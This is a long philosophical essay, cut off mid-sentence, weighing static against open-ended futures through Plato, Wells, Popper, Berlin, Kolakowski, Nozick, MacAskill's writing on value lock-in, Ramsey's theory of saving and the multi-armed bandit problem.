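# Static Perfection or Open-Ended Change: What Makes a Future Good

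## What it means for a future to be static or open-ended

Static and open-ended futures are rival ideals for a civilisation. A static future reaches some condition and stays in it. An open-ended future has no final state and keeps producing things, ideas or ways of living that are new to it. Political philosophers and theologians argued over which is better long before anyone could bring either about, and people who write about humanity's long-term future have recently taken up the argument again.

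A static future might contain a civilisation that has found the best way to live after working on the problem for a few thousand years. Its people live in towns of about the right size, do work they enjoy, fall in love, make music, and die at four hundred without much regret. Each generation lives as its parents did, because every alternative anyone tried turned out worse. In an open-ended future, a civilisation keeps changing. It invents new arts, senses and kinds of family, keeps some, drops others, and after a thousand years would be hardly recognisable. Many of its experiments fail, and the people living through those failures have worse lives than anyone in the static civilisation.

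Someone who prefers the towns will point to those failures. If people already live in the best way, any departure leaves somebody worse off, and it is hard to see what could make up for that. *The Reified Referent*, a 2026 forum post, gives more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness, and raises a similar worry that prizing variety will stretch the range of experience towards the bad end as well as the good, away from stability and perhaps from tranquility. Someone who prefers the restless civilisation thinks about everything the townspeople will never come across, such as the music nobody there will write. They may also doubt the premise, because it is unclear how the townspeople would know that they had found the best way to live and not just the best way they had thought of.

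The novelist H. G. Wells (1905) drew the same contrast in *A Modern Utopia*. He complained that utopias planned before Darwin were "all perfect and static States", where one happy generation followed another just like it. A modern utopia, he thought, had to be "kinetic", only "a hopeful stage, leading to a long ascent of stages". Plato's republic is the most famous of the older kind. The philosopher John Passmore (1970), in *The Perfectibility of Man*, describes it as harmonious, orderly, stable and unified, with each citizen doing the one job that suits his nature. He compares this kind of perfection to a clock whose parts all work together. Most changes to such a clock would be faults. Passmore also warns that a society which values harmony and stability above everything may keep up an appearance of order only by suppressing freedom and creative experiment.

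Even Wells's kinetic utopia keeps some things fixed. It has one government for the whole planet, because Wells thought no smaller state could keep out the rest of the world. It also has one common language, though its speakers never stop changing it. Calling a future static or open-ended is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies what stays fixed.

### Four things that can stay fixed

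A future can be static in the experiences people have, the activities they pursue, the institutions they live under, or the values that guide all of these. Fixing one of these often leaves the others free to change.

People's experiences can stay fixed while their activities change. If engineers found a way to keep everyone in the same calm contentment whatever they were doing, people might still spend one century digging canals and the next studying beetles. (If everyone instead relived a single perfect afternoon, thought for thought, their activities would be fixed too, at least as far as they could tell.) The reverse is also possible. A village that does nothing but play chess has one activity, with rules that never vary, but its players will still reach positions that nobody has seen before.

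Institutions can outlast almost everything else in the societies they govern. The US Constitution is an imperfect example, since Americans have amended it 27 times, but its basic frame dates from 1787, and very little in their daily life is that old. The extreme case is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). The agency must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine far more intelligent than any human could qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

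Bostrom holds that a singleton, despite its name, could contain an enormous variety of people and groups, each pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does now. If the singleton were a machine, people living under it might hardly notice it from day to day, because it might only enforce a few background conditions such as security. It might even increase diversity if that served its goals.

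Fixed values can drive everything else to change. William Godwin, the eighteenth-century founder of philosophical anarchism, recognised a single, unchanging rule of conduct, justice, which required each person to do everything in their power for the benefit of the whole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) explains, Godwin thought moral and political improvement came from a growing understanding of truth, and that this growth had no limit. He distrusted government largely because he thought it stood still while the human mind moved. "We should never stand still", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Godwin: Flux vs. Stasis*, though he wanted the change to be "moderate and as it were imperceptible, but continual". He also admitted that minds have their own inertia, so people would have to work to keep changing.

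Value lock-in is the usual term for a situation in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes it as the point when "the values that control actions stop changing". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more careful definition, which the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under this definition, powerful actors might end up with any of a wide range of values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

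This definition makes lock-in a matter of degree, and it covers rulers who could change their minds but never will, whom MacAskill regards as a central case. It also distinguishes lock-in from a singleton. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but it might revise its values every generation. Hanson points out that values could also settle without any ruler if competition kept favouring the same ones.

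Two of MacAskill's cases are harder to classify as static or open-ended. One is a set of values that includes a procedure for revising them. For example, a society might reopen every moral question once a century under rules of debate that nobody may change, so that its convictions change while its method stays fixed. The other is a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, where conditions change from year to year but the cycle never ends.

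### Variety, novelty and growth

People who dislike the idea of a static future tend to say that it lacks change, but they may mean that it lacks variety, novelty, or growth. Variety is difference among the things that exist, whether or not any of them is new. Novelty is newness to one mind or to the whole world. Growth is getting better by some standard.

Variety, novelty and growth can each occur without one of the others. The four seasons differ greatly from each other, but after a few years they are all familiar. Random drift produces novelty without growth. The vowels of a language shift over the centuries until people make sounds their ancestors never made, yet they communicate no better as a result. A violinist who spends a year practising one sonata grows, but her playing has very little variety.

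Something can be new to a person without being new to the world. When Robert Scott's party reached the South Pole in January 1912, none of its members had been there before, but Roald Amundsen's party had arrived five weeks earlier. Similarly, a future in which nobody ever discovers anything new to the world could still give each child born into it a lifetime of things that are new to that child.

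Growth has to be measured against a standard, and people disagree about which standard to use. Passmore contrasts a Buddhist ideal of disengagement with a humanistic ideal of involvement; a man who gave up public life to meditate would be growing by the first and declining by the second. Growth can also continue forever while becoming too small to notice. Suppose a society closes half of its remaining distance to perfection every century. It is halfway there after one century and three quarters of the way after two, and it keeps improving without ever becoming perfect. After twenty centuries, the remaining gap is less than a millionth of the original, and anyone living there would think the society was static.

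These distinctions affect which arguments support which future. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill describes a world he calls Variety, in which a vast number of people lead very good lives and hardly any two of those lives are much alike. The description leaves open when these people live, so they might all follow ways of life that existed from the start and that nobody has added to since. Someone who wants Variety therefore has no reason yet to oppose a static future, provided that what stays fixed is rich enough.

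MacAskill's examples of goods that lose value when repeated are less clear-cut. The first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to have more value than any replica, and the first arrival at the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. But a replica both closely resembles the original and comes after it. We can't tell from the examples alone which of these lowers its value, and so we can't tell whether we care about variety or novelty.

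### Valuing something for itself, and adding up value

People can value variety instrumentally, for its effects, or intrinsically, for itself. A farmer who plants ten kinds of potato because no single blight is likely to kill them all values variety instrumentally. If she could get one potato that was immune to every blight, she would no longer have that reason to plant ten. Someone who values variety intrinsically would think a world with ten kinds was better even then. The same distinction applies to novelty, growth and stability. Some people want a settled society because it prevents wars, and others because they think there is something good about a thing that lasts.

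MacAskill thinks variety is good in itself, but he describes two ways a sceptic could explain away that intuition. Perhaps variety only seems good because it helps people explore and learn. Or perhaps we don't know what is valuable, and favouring variety is a sensible hedge. Both explanations are hard to rule out in ordinary life, because variety nearly always has useful effects too. They would be easier to test in the "solved world" of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

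It also matters how one adds up the good in a world. On the total view, one outcome is better than another when it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. The total view is the simplest member of a family that *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls additive. (An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which.) To find the value of a population on an additive theory, take each individual's welfare w, put it through some function f, and add up the results:

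V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

On the total view f does nothing, so that f(w) = w.

All additive theories treat value as separable. Roughly, the value that a moment or life adds does not depend on what else exists or came before. More exactly, if X, Y and Z are groups of lives, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X alone is better than Y alone, so we can ignore whatever two options share when comparing them.

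Suppose a million people have each spent the same afternoon by a lake, worth 10 units of wellbeing to each of them, and there is room for one more afternoon. It could be spent at the lake again, for 10 units, or on a mountain nobody has ever climbed, for 9. These figures already include any pleasure in being first. On the total view, the lake is better because it brings total wellbeing to 10,000,010 rather than 10,000,009. It would be better by the same one unit if nobody had ever seen the lake. Anyone who prefers the mountain *because* a million people have already had the lake afternoon is denying that value is separable.

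Giving up separability is a real drawback. Without it, the right choice between two populations we might create in the future may depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems odd. But MacAskill points out that anyone who values variety for itself has to accept some violation of separability, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives there are.

Someone who holds the total view will devote resources to discovery as long as the next discovery might raise total wellbeing. When no discovery can, and resources are limited, the best plan on this view is to find whichever life yields the most wellbeing for the resources it uses and produce that life over and over. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill reports that some readers think this uniform world really is the best possible future.

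### Why the question has become practical

For most of history nobody could have made a society permanent, because rulers died and their heirs wanted different things. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that this may soon change, mainly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could, for instance, enforce a constitution indefinitely. As a rough guide to timing, he cites an August 2025 forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

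That figure is one philosopher's judgement, and MacAskill says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. He also considers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux, so there is no reason to expect it to stop. He answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in a slot. The comparison shows only that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux, and he relies on the particular technologies to argue that history is like a roulette wheel.

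If he is even partly right, people alive today may have to decide how much of the future to settle. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, advises them not to pick a final destination yet. He is wary of designing an ideal society because past designs have aged badly, and he thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time (Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering") gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. He would aim instead for a waystation, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests, among other conditions, that a wide range of futures should stay possible and that the arrangements which keep them possible should be hard for anyone to overturn. His waystation would hold some institutions fixed to keep the larger question open. Its people might still choose a static future, perhaps deciding to settle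 down in the towns after deliberating for ten thousand years.

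## Popper, Berlin and the case against a finished society

The people of the settled towns could start their defense with Plato. In Book II of *The Republic*, Socrates asks whether a god would ever change shape, as Homer's gods often do. He argues first that nothing outside a god could force it to change, because things in good condition are the hardest to alter. Food and drink affect a healthy body least, wind and heat affect a vigorous plant least, and a well-made house wears slowly. He then asks whether a god might change itself. "If he change at all he can only change for the worse", Adeimantus answers, since a god lacks no virtue or beauty. Socrates concludes that the gods stay as they are, because nobody would choose to become worse.

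The argument is about gods, but it seems to apply to anything that is already as good as it can be, and Plato treats the city in the dialogue in much the same way. In Book IV of the *Republic*, its guardians keep out both wealth and poverty, partly because each brings innovation. They let the city grow only as long as it remains unified. Above all, they must watch for new kinds of music, because Socrates believes that musical styles never change without unsettling the most basic political conventions. The citizens themselves, however, are supposed to improve, and the schooling stays fixed for that purpose. A sound education produces good natures, and people with good natures who receive the same education turn out better than their parents.

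Adeimantus's answer covers change for the better and change for the worse, but omits change to something equally good. If two conditions tie for best, a perfect being could move back and forth between them and lose nothing. The argument is also conditional, since it gives a reason to keep the best society once we have it, but no reason to think that we have it or that a best society exists.

### Popper on plans that nobody can correct

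In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that Plato saw all change as decay and designed a city to stop it. People in a closed, tribal society have security and few doubts, while those in an open society live among strangers and must take responsibility for their own lives without knowing enough to be sure of anything. *The Open Society*, a UCL Press chapter on Popper, quotes his description of the passage from closed to open as "one of the deepest revolutions through which mankind has passed". Popper thought that many people could not bear this change, and that some of the greatest Western thinkers had offered them a way back under the name of utopia.

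Popper's diagnosis of Plato's motives doesn't show that Plato was wrong. His main argument starts from ignorance. We understand societies poorly, so any plan for one will contain mistakes, and it matters whether people can find them. If a government introduces health insurance and it works badly, people can see roughly what went wrong and change it. But if the government remakes property, schooling, the family and the courts all at once and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change did the damage. Ten simultaneous reforms can be sorted into helpful and harmful ones in 1,024 ways, with only one overall result to go on.

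Popper therefore recommended "piecemeal" reform, which changes one institution at a time, with science as the model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the people and institutions of an open society to have the same critical spirit as natural science. *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)* (2003) adds that scientists and citizens of an open society are both ready to admit mistakes, and that both make progress through critical discussion.

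Popper thought grand plans were likely to go wrong, and in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address, he explains why he also expected them to turn brutal. He begins with an argument that he admits is attractive. An action is rational only if it serves some end, so rational politics must first settle the ultimate end, the ideal state, and then work towards it. He objects that science cannot choose between ultimate ends. People with different ideal states are therefore much like people with different religions, and those who cannot persuade their rivals will have to crush them.

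Building an ideal state takes many years, during which people's ideas change, and a goal that seemed obviously right at the start may seem less so halfway through. If the builders then adopt a new goal, they may find that everything they have done so far has taken them further from it. They can avoid this only by keeping the goal fixed, and to do that they must use propaganda and suppress criticism. Suppressing criticism also keeps them from hearing about their mistakes.

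Popper did not object to political ideals as such. He pointed out that states had learned to suppress crime without tyranny, which people had once declared impossible, and he saw no reason why an international police force should not work too. He advised attacking definite evils directly, for instance by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or building hospitals, and leaving happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer from poverty or disease can describe it, whereas we know ideal societies only from dreams.

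It is unclear how much of this would still hold if people knew what the best society was and freely chose it, since there would be no mistakes to hide and no rivals to crush. The settled towns are an awkward case for Popper because their founders spent several thousand years trying alternatives and dropping the ones that turned out worse, which is close to his own method. A society that removed the most urgent evil in each generation might eventually run out of urgent evils and become static without anyone having planned it.

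Two of his worries would remain, though. The founders may have chosen freely, but a girl born in the towns six hundred years later did not. If she hears about the alternatives and prefers the towns, nobody has to force her to stay. If she prefers something else, the towns must either let her try it or find a way to keep her quiet. Each generation has to be offered the choice again, and a society that keeps offering it will stay static only as long as people keep agreeing.

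The other worry is whether the townspeople could know that no society would be better than theirs. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge, since anyone who could say today exactly what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. To know that no society could be better, the townspeople would have to know that nobody will ever think of a better one. Having tried everything they could think of gives them good evidence for this, but not enough to know it.

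These worries give the towns a reason to protect their critics and keep the means of changing course. Both safeguards would matter even more in a permanent order that covered the whole world. But the worries give the towns no reason to change anything if the critics have nothing better to suggest.

### Berlin on goods that exclude each other

Popper leaves open the possibility that a perfect society exists beyond our knowledge. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, thought the idea of a perfect society made no sense. In *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West* (1978), he observed that most, perhaps all, utopias are static, because people whose natural wishes are all satisfied have nothing to change. The essay is one of four in his book *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* that share the theme of utopia, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

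Another of the four is *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988. In it, Berlin recalls that the great philosophers he read as a student disagreed about nearly everything but shared the assumptions that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. He compares these answers to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Even a thinker who doubted that people would ever finish the puzzle could believe that it had a solution, known perhaps to the angels or to God. The comparison also helps to explain why utopias are static, since moving the pieces of a finished jigsaw cannot improve it.

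Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt that all good values are compatible. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which he thought needed brave, able rulers who knew how to seize opportunities, and patriotic citizens who were proud of their state. People who practised Christian humility would not build such a state, and ruthless men would trample on them. Machiavelli said that one could not have both and left his readers to choose, without claiming that the Christian virtues were false. Berlin then found a similar idea about whole cultures in Giambattista Vico, the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher. Vico's Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressed the weak, but their way of seeing the world produced the *Iliad*, and later, gentler societies could not produce another.

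Berlin thought conflicts between goods were everywhere. "We are doomed to choose," he wrote, "and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." Complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs, strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and people cannot be fully spontaneous while planning everything carefully. If someone promises a world in which these goods no longer conflict, Berlin replies that the words must have changed their meaning, and that the things in harmony there are not what we call liberty or justice.

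Berlin denied that his pluralism was relativism. He argued that we can understand why people lived by values we reject, and even imagine living by them ourselves, which would be impossible if values were only tastes, like a preference for coffee over champagne. A later essay on his work in The New York Review of Books also stresses that he saw the conflict of values as a universal truth about human beings, not a form of scepticism.

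The Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski (1982) illustrates the problem in *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered* by joking that he would like to live deep in virgin mountain forest, on a lake shore, at the corner of Madison Avenue and the Champs-Élysées, in a small tidy town. No such place exists, but he could still compare all the places that do and find that he liked one best.

The same reply works against Berlin. Imagine that only three societies are possible, and score each out of ten for liberty and for equality:

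| Society | Liberty | Equality | Both count equally | Liberty counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 9 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Equal | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

No society scores nine on both goods, as Berlin would expect. Mixed is the best of the three if the two goods count equally, but it ties with Free if liberty counts double. The goods conflict in the same way under both weightings, so the conflict alone does not determine whether there is a single best society.

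Berlin would probably object to adding the scores. He thought that the visions of different cultures were incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Then Free might be neither better than Mixed, nor worse, nor exactly as good. One sign of this would be that raising Free's liberty from 9 to 9.1 still did not make it better than Mixed, whereas any improvement would break a tie. Even so, the people of Mixed would have no reason to leave, because although they lack something that the people of Free have, moving would not make them better off overall. Berlin's argument rules out a society that has every good, but it still allows for one that nothing surpasses, and that society could be static.

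Berlin's pluralism undermines the case for making everybody live in a finished society. If several ways of living are unsurpassed, nobody can justify forcing people from one into another on the ground that it is better. Berlin thought that people who believed in a final solution would accept any sacrifice to reach it, because they expected it to make humanity happy for ever.

The argument might also give some support to change. A civilisation that spent a thousand years as Free and the next thousand as Mixed would, over its whole history, enjoy goods that no single society can combine. It wouldn't need novelty, since it could rotate among three familiar arrangements for ever. But a civilisation that keeps changing also keeps losing things, as in Vico's example, where the Homeric world's kind of poetry became impossible once that world disappeared. It is difficult to say whether the gains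 are worth the losses without making the comparisons that Berlin distrusts.

Berlin also makes a more practical argument, that every solution creates a new situation with its own problems. Children get the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for, forget the old ills, and face difficulties that the solutions caused. He thought this would continue forever, in unpredictable ways. This is a fair description of history so far, but it is weaker as a forecast, both for the reason MacAskill gives with his roulette wheel and because people might become quite good at solving such problems after several thousand years of practice.

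Berlin himself proposes only that societies avoid extremes of suffering, balance liberty against equality case by case, and maintain an "uneasy equilibrium" that always needs repair. He admits that this sounds a little dull. His proposal is less opposed to a static future than it may seem, because people could keep repairing the same equilibrium for a very long time.

### Conflict and dissatisfaction

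In *Out of Utopia* (1958), the German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf used utopias to criticize his own profession. He noted that writers from Plato to Orwell had imagined societies without change by leaving out disagreement about values, deep conflicts of interest, and contact with the rest of the world. Dahrendorf thought the leading sociologists of his day, above all Talcott Parsons, described real societies in much the same way, as self-maintaining systems in which conflict is a kind of malfunction.

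Dahrendorf argued that change and conflict are normal wherever people live together, so sociologists should ask what prevents a society from changing rather than what makes it change. On this view, a visitor who found the towns just as they were a thousand years earlier should look for whatever is holding them still. This suspicion is useful because it would lead the visitor to check for censors and secret police before admiring the calm. But the visitor might check thoroughly and find only people who like their lives. Dahrendorf generalised from the societies that sociologists know, none of which had solved its main problems.

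Kolakowski argues that conflict never stops because human needs have no limit. He uses the word "utopia" only for the belief that human effort can bring about an unsurpassable condition, with nothing left to correct. We could imagine a universal brotherhood of wolves, he says, because wolves have limited needs that could all be satisfied. People who are free and creative keep wanting new things, and their wants conflict. A society could satisfy everyone completely only by stopping their needs from growing, and that would require them to lose their freedom and creativity. Such a society would stagnate, because dissatisfaction drives progress in technology, science and art.

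Kolakowski thought the eighteenth-century writer Dom Deschamps was the most consistent utopian, because he accepted that people in a perfect society would be as alike and interchangeable as coins from one mint. Kolakowski remarks that stones would be equally happy there. He also notices that although philosophers have often dreamed of a final foundation for knowledge, hardly anyone has dreamed of the ultimate poem. Readers can think a poem is perfect without thinking that poets should stop writing.

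The step from satisfaction to stagnation is doubtful. A chess player can be happy with the game and still look for a new opening, though some inventions do come from discomfort. Kolakowski says that a stagnant utopia would mark the end of the human race as we know it. Perhaps it would, but he needs a further argument to show that whatever replaced us would have worse lives.

His conclusion is less hostile to utopia than this suggests. Human brotherhood is disastrous as a political programme, because governments that try to guarantee it become tyrannies, but we need it as a "guiding sign". He borrows Kant's distinction between an idea that gives us a direction and one that describes a state we can reach. Without any such ideal, he thinks, the sceptics would win completely and society would stagnate too. People can stop changing their society because they no longer believe anything could be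 better, as well as because they believe it is already perfect.

### Utopias that keep moving

H. G. Wells had accepted much of this criticism forty years before Popper made it, and had designed a different kind of utopia in response. He complained that the old utopias contained no individuals, and compared them to the printed key to a picture of a coronation, in which each face is a numbered oval. He designed his kinetic utopia for the sake of individuals and the friction between them. He even rejected the idea of a perfectly logical world language, because people could design one only if they had settled the basic categories of human thought for good, and he doubted that they ever would.

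Wells does not promise to end conflict. He says in a later chapter that a modern utopia can make the struggle between people more orderly and humane, but that some will still fail. Kolakowski's charge that utopians offer both complete satisfaction and progress therefore does not apply to him, since he offers only progress.

Critics of utopia also noticed a problem with endless progress. Berlin quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked after the failed revolutions of 1848, "If progress is the end, for whom are we working?" Herzen pictured progress as an idol that backs away as the workers approach and tells them that everything will be beautiful after their death. He thought a goal had to be closer than that, and should at least be the labourer's wage or some pleasure in the work. Popper warned that if we sacrifice this generation for a better one, the same principle will require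 us to sacrifice the better one for its successor.

Both were thinking of revolutionaries with a final goal, but the complaint is more serious for a civilisation without one, because no generation ever arrives to enjoy the results. Wells can answer it only if each stage of the ascent is worth living in for its own sake. He would have to show that even the people in the restless civilisation's many failed experiments had not been merely useful to somebody else.

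Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, tried to avoid choosing one society. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he gives a long list of people that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like. A community can be as strict as its members wish, but nobody has to join it and anyone may leave. Nozick contrasts designing the best society in advance with filtering, where people try out many communities, abandon the bad ones and improve the rest.

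Nozick's framework of separate communities that people are free to leave answers much of Popper's and Berlin's case against a finished society. Mistakes stay small, and people can show that they have noticed one by moving out. Goods that cannot exist together in one town can exist in neighbouring towns. The framework still has no room for a few goods, such as those of the utopians Nozick calls imperialistic, who want to force everyone into a single pattern. He acknowledges that children are a problem too, because somebody has to make sure they learn about other communities. The right to leave is also worth less to a person who would lose her family and her language by leaving.

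Nozick's framework is itself fixed, since a community that abolished the right to leave would break it. Communities within the framework may change in any other way, but they don't have to. If every community slowly came to resemble the settled towns because people kept moving to those towns, Nozick would not object.

Some scholars think the whole debate rests on a misreading of the utopian tradition. Lyman Tower Sargent argued in *The Three Faces of Utopianism Revisited* (1994) that very few utopian writers believed their societies were perfect, and that scholars should stop using the word "perfect" in their definitions of utopia. Thomas More's Utopians eagerly learn Greek and printing from their visitors, and pray that God will show them any better form of government or religion than their own. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* centres on a research institute. In *Demand the Impossible* (1986),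 Tom Moylan described the "critical utopias" of the 1970s, such as Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, in which an anarchist society has become bound by habit and some of its members set out to disrupt it again.

Kolakowski knew there were exceptions. He credits Charles Fourier, the French socialist, with seeing that people need variety and distinction and trying to provide for both. But he says utopias that combine happiness with progress, such as Marx's, survive only because they are inconsistent. That is true if happiness means having nothing left to want. More's Utopians are happy in a weaker sense, since they believe they live in the best commonwealth there is but would still like to hear of a better one.

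## The case that a stable optimum loses nothing

More's Utopians would change their laws if somebody showed them a better commonwealth, but nobody could do that if theirs were already the best attainable. A defender of the settled towns can generalise this argument. Suppose someone scores every condition a civilisation could reach, counting everything that matters, including any pleasure in surprise and any worth discovery has in itself. The towns score 100 points, and the best of the restless alternatives scores 97, of which 12 are for novelty. A critic who objects that the towns have too little novelty is counting those 12 points twice. Leaving the towns for the best alternative would still mean a loss of three points.

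This improves on the argument Plato has Socrates and Adeimantus make, because the towns only have to be the best attainable condition, not a perfect one. It also answers people who want experiments for practical reasons. If an experiment would lead to something better, the towns were not the best attainable condition, and their defender has no reason to keep people in them.

The argument that a stable optimum loses nothing is hard to fault if conditions can be scored one at a time. But scoring them that way assumes that the value of a condition doesn't depend on how long people have been in it or what they did before. In music, the value of a note depends on how long it is held and which notes came before it, so holding the loveliest note would not make the best piece. The best thing a civilisation can attain may likewise be a path through many conditions, in which case no single condition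 is the optimum.

### Three versions of one choice

Suppose a civilisation can have one experience in each period. Experience A is worth 10 and experience B is worth 9. The best plan depends on how repetition affects their value.

| Effect of repetition | A forever, per period | A and B in turn, per period | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | A forever |
| An experience is worth half if it repeats the one just before | 5, after the first | 9.5 | A and B in turn |
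| An experience permanently loses half its value with each use | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 | Keep finding new kinds |

In the first version value is separable, and the civilisation should have A for ever. B is never worth the lost unit.

In the second, the civilisation should alternate between A and B, for an average of 9.5. Having A twice and then B would bring 10, 5 and 9, an average of 8. But the civilisation still has no use for a new experience unless it is worth more than 9. Adding an experience C worth 8 to the rotation, for example, would lower the average to 9. The optimum is a fixed cycle of two experiences, which people could repeat indefinitely.

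In the third version, A brings 10, then 5, then 2.5, and can never bring more than 20 in total, however long the civilisation lasts. B can never bring more than 18. Together they can bring at most 38, less than four periods of A brought in the first version. A longer list of experiences would last longer, but repeating any finite list brings less and less value, so no cycle can be best. A new experience worth only 6 would be better than a second period of A, which is worth 5. The civilisation therefore has to keep finding new kinds of experience for as long as there are any to find.

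The defender's argument holds in all three versions because each optimum already includes the full value of novelty, so leaving it loses value. In the third version, though, people who stick to the optimum never settle anywhere. The argument gives us a reason to stay on the best path, but we can't infer from it whether that path stays in one state, repeats a cycle, or never returns to the same state.

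One difference between the second version and the third is whether the losses are permanent. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) pointed out that interest in familiar things returns with time, so eating strawberries every six months may not keep getting less enjoyable. If every experience recovered fully after a hundred periods of rest, a person could rotate through a little over a hundred experiences forever and enjoy each one fully every time. Another commenter suggested that we should assign value to whole histories, such as strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, rather than to eating strawberries.

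The towns can offer each generation the same things if A loses value only for people who have had it before, but not if it loses value for everyone once anyone has had it.

MacAskill, of Forethought, offers some evidence against the first version. He asks readers to choose between an extremely long life of varied, wonderful experiences and a life that repeats its single best moment. He expects many people to refuse the repetition, even if they set boredom aside. They may, but it is difficult to imagine the second life without also imagining being bored by it. And someone who refuses to repeat one moment forever might accept a repeating cycle of ten thousand, so we can't tell from this choice whether to prefer a long cycle or an open-ended life.

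### Ramsey's Bliss

Economists have a classic model of a society that reaches a best state and stays there. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving reduces people's enjoyment now but builds up capital that lets them enjoy more later. Ramsey dismissed the possibility that enjoyment might rise without limit, because he thought economic causes alone could not bring that about. More capital may eventually stop adding to income or leisure, people may already be enjoying themselves as much as anyone could conceive, or enjoyment may keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. In each case, Ramsey called the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment "Bliss".

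Ramsey refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, which he thought "ethically indefensible". This left him with a technical problem that HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains. Over an endless future, undiscounted totals can be infinite, and nobody can say which of two infinite totals is greater. He therefore added up how far each plan falls short of Bliss:

R = ∫₀^∞ [B − U(Cₜ)] dt

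Here B is Bliss, U(Cₜ) is the enjoyment people get from what they consume at time t, and the best plan has the smallest total shortfall, R. A nation that spends ten years 5 units below Bliss before reaching it has a shortfall of 50. Another that spends twenty years only 2 units below has a shortfall of 40, so its plan is better, even though both nations enjoy Bliss forever afterwards. A nation that always stays a fixed distance below Bliss has an infinite shortfall, so Ramsey thought reaching or approaching Bliss was infinitely better than any other course.

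Ramsey derived from this the rule that the rate of saving, multiplied by the enjoyment from spending one more pound, should equal the current distance from Bliss. In his illustration, Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment, which a family gets from £5,000 a year. A family with £500 should spend only £200, which brings 3 units and leaves it 5 short. At that level an extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit, so the family should save 5 × 60, or £300. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

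Once at Bliss, people stop saving and their rate of enjoyment never changes again. The model is the same whether their activities change every day or never, because Ramsey ignored differences between kinds of goods and treated consumption as one quantity. He also assumed that enjoyments at different times can be calculated independently and added up. This makes value separable, as in the first version of the example, where staying put is best by assumption. His theory shows what a stable optimum would be like and how to reach it, but it can't show that repetition loses no value.

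Ramsey left out inventions too, except those that people could foresee as a result of growing wealth. He acknowledged that other inventions might raise Bliss by giving people new needs, and saw this as a reason to save more. After such an invention, a nation that had reached Bliss would find that it had further to go. So a society that seems to have found the best way to live still has to decide how much effort to put into looking for a better one.

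### How long it pays to keep looking

Statisticians study a simple version of this question as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. The gambler can pull the machine that has done best so far, which is called exploitation, or pull another to learn more about it, which is called exploration. Exploration usually means accepting lower expected winnings on that pull. Doctors face the same problem when they test several treatments on many patients in turn.

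A gambler who always pulls the leading machine may get stuck with a bad one, because the best machine may have had an unlucky start. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes a remedy the statistician proposed in 1952 for two machines. The gambler pulls the leading machine except at preset, increasingly rare times, when they must pull the one they have tried less. They could reserve pulls 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for one machine, and the pull after each of these for the other. In a million pulls, this would force them to try the worse machine about a thousand times, but their average winnings would still approach those of someone who knew from the start which machine was better.

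In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985), Tze Leung Lai and Robbins worked out how little exploration a gambler can get away with. They proved that any rule which does well whatever the machines turn out to pay must, in the long run, try a worse machine at least about

(ln n) / I

times in n pulls. The number I measures how quickly results from the worse machine reveal that it is not as good as the best one. If the worse machine pays out 80% of the time and the better one 90%, then

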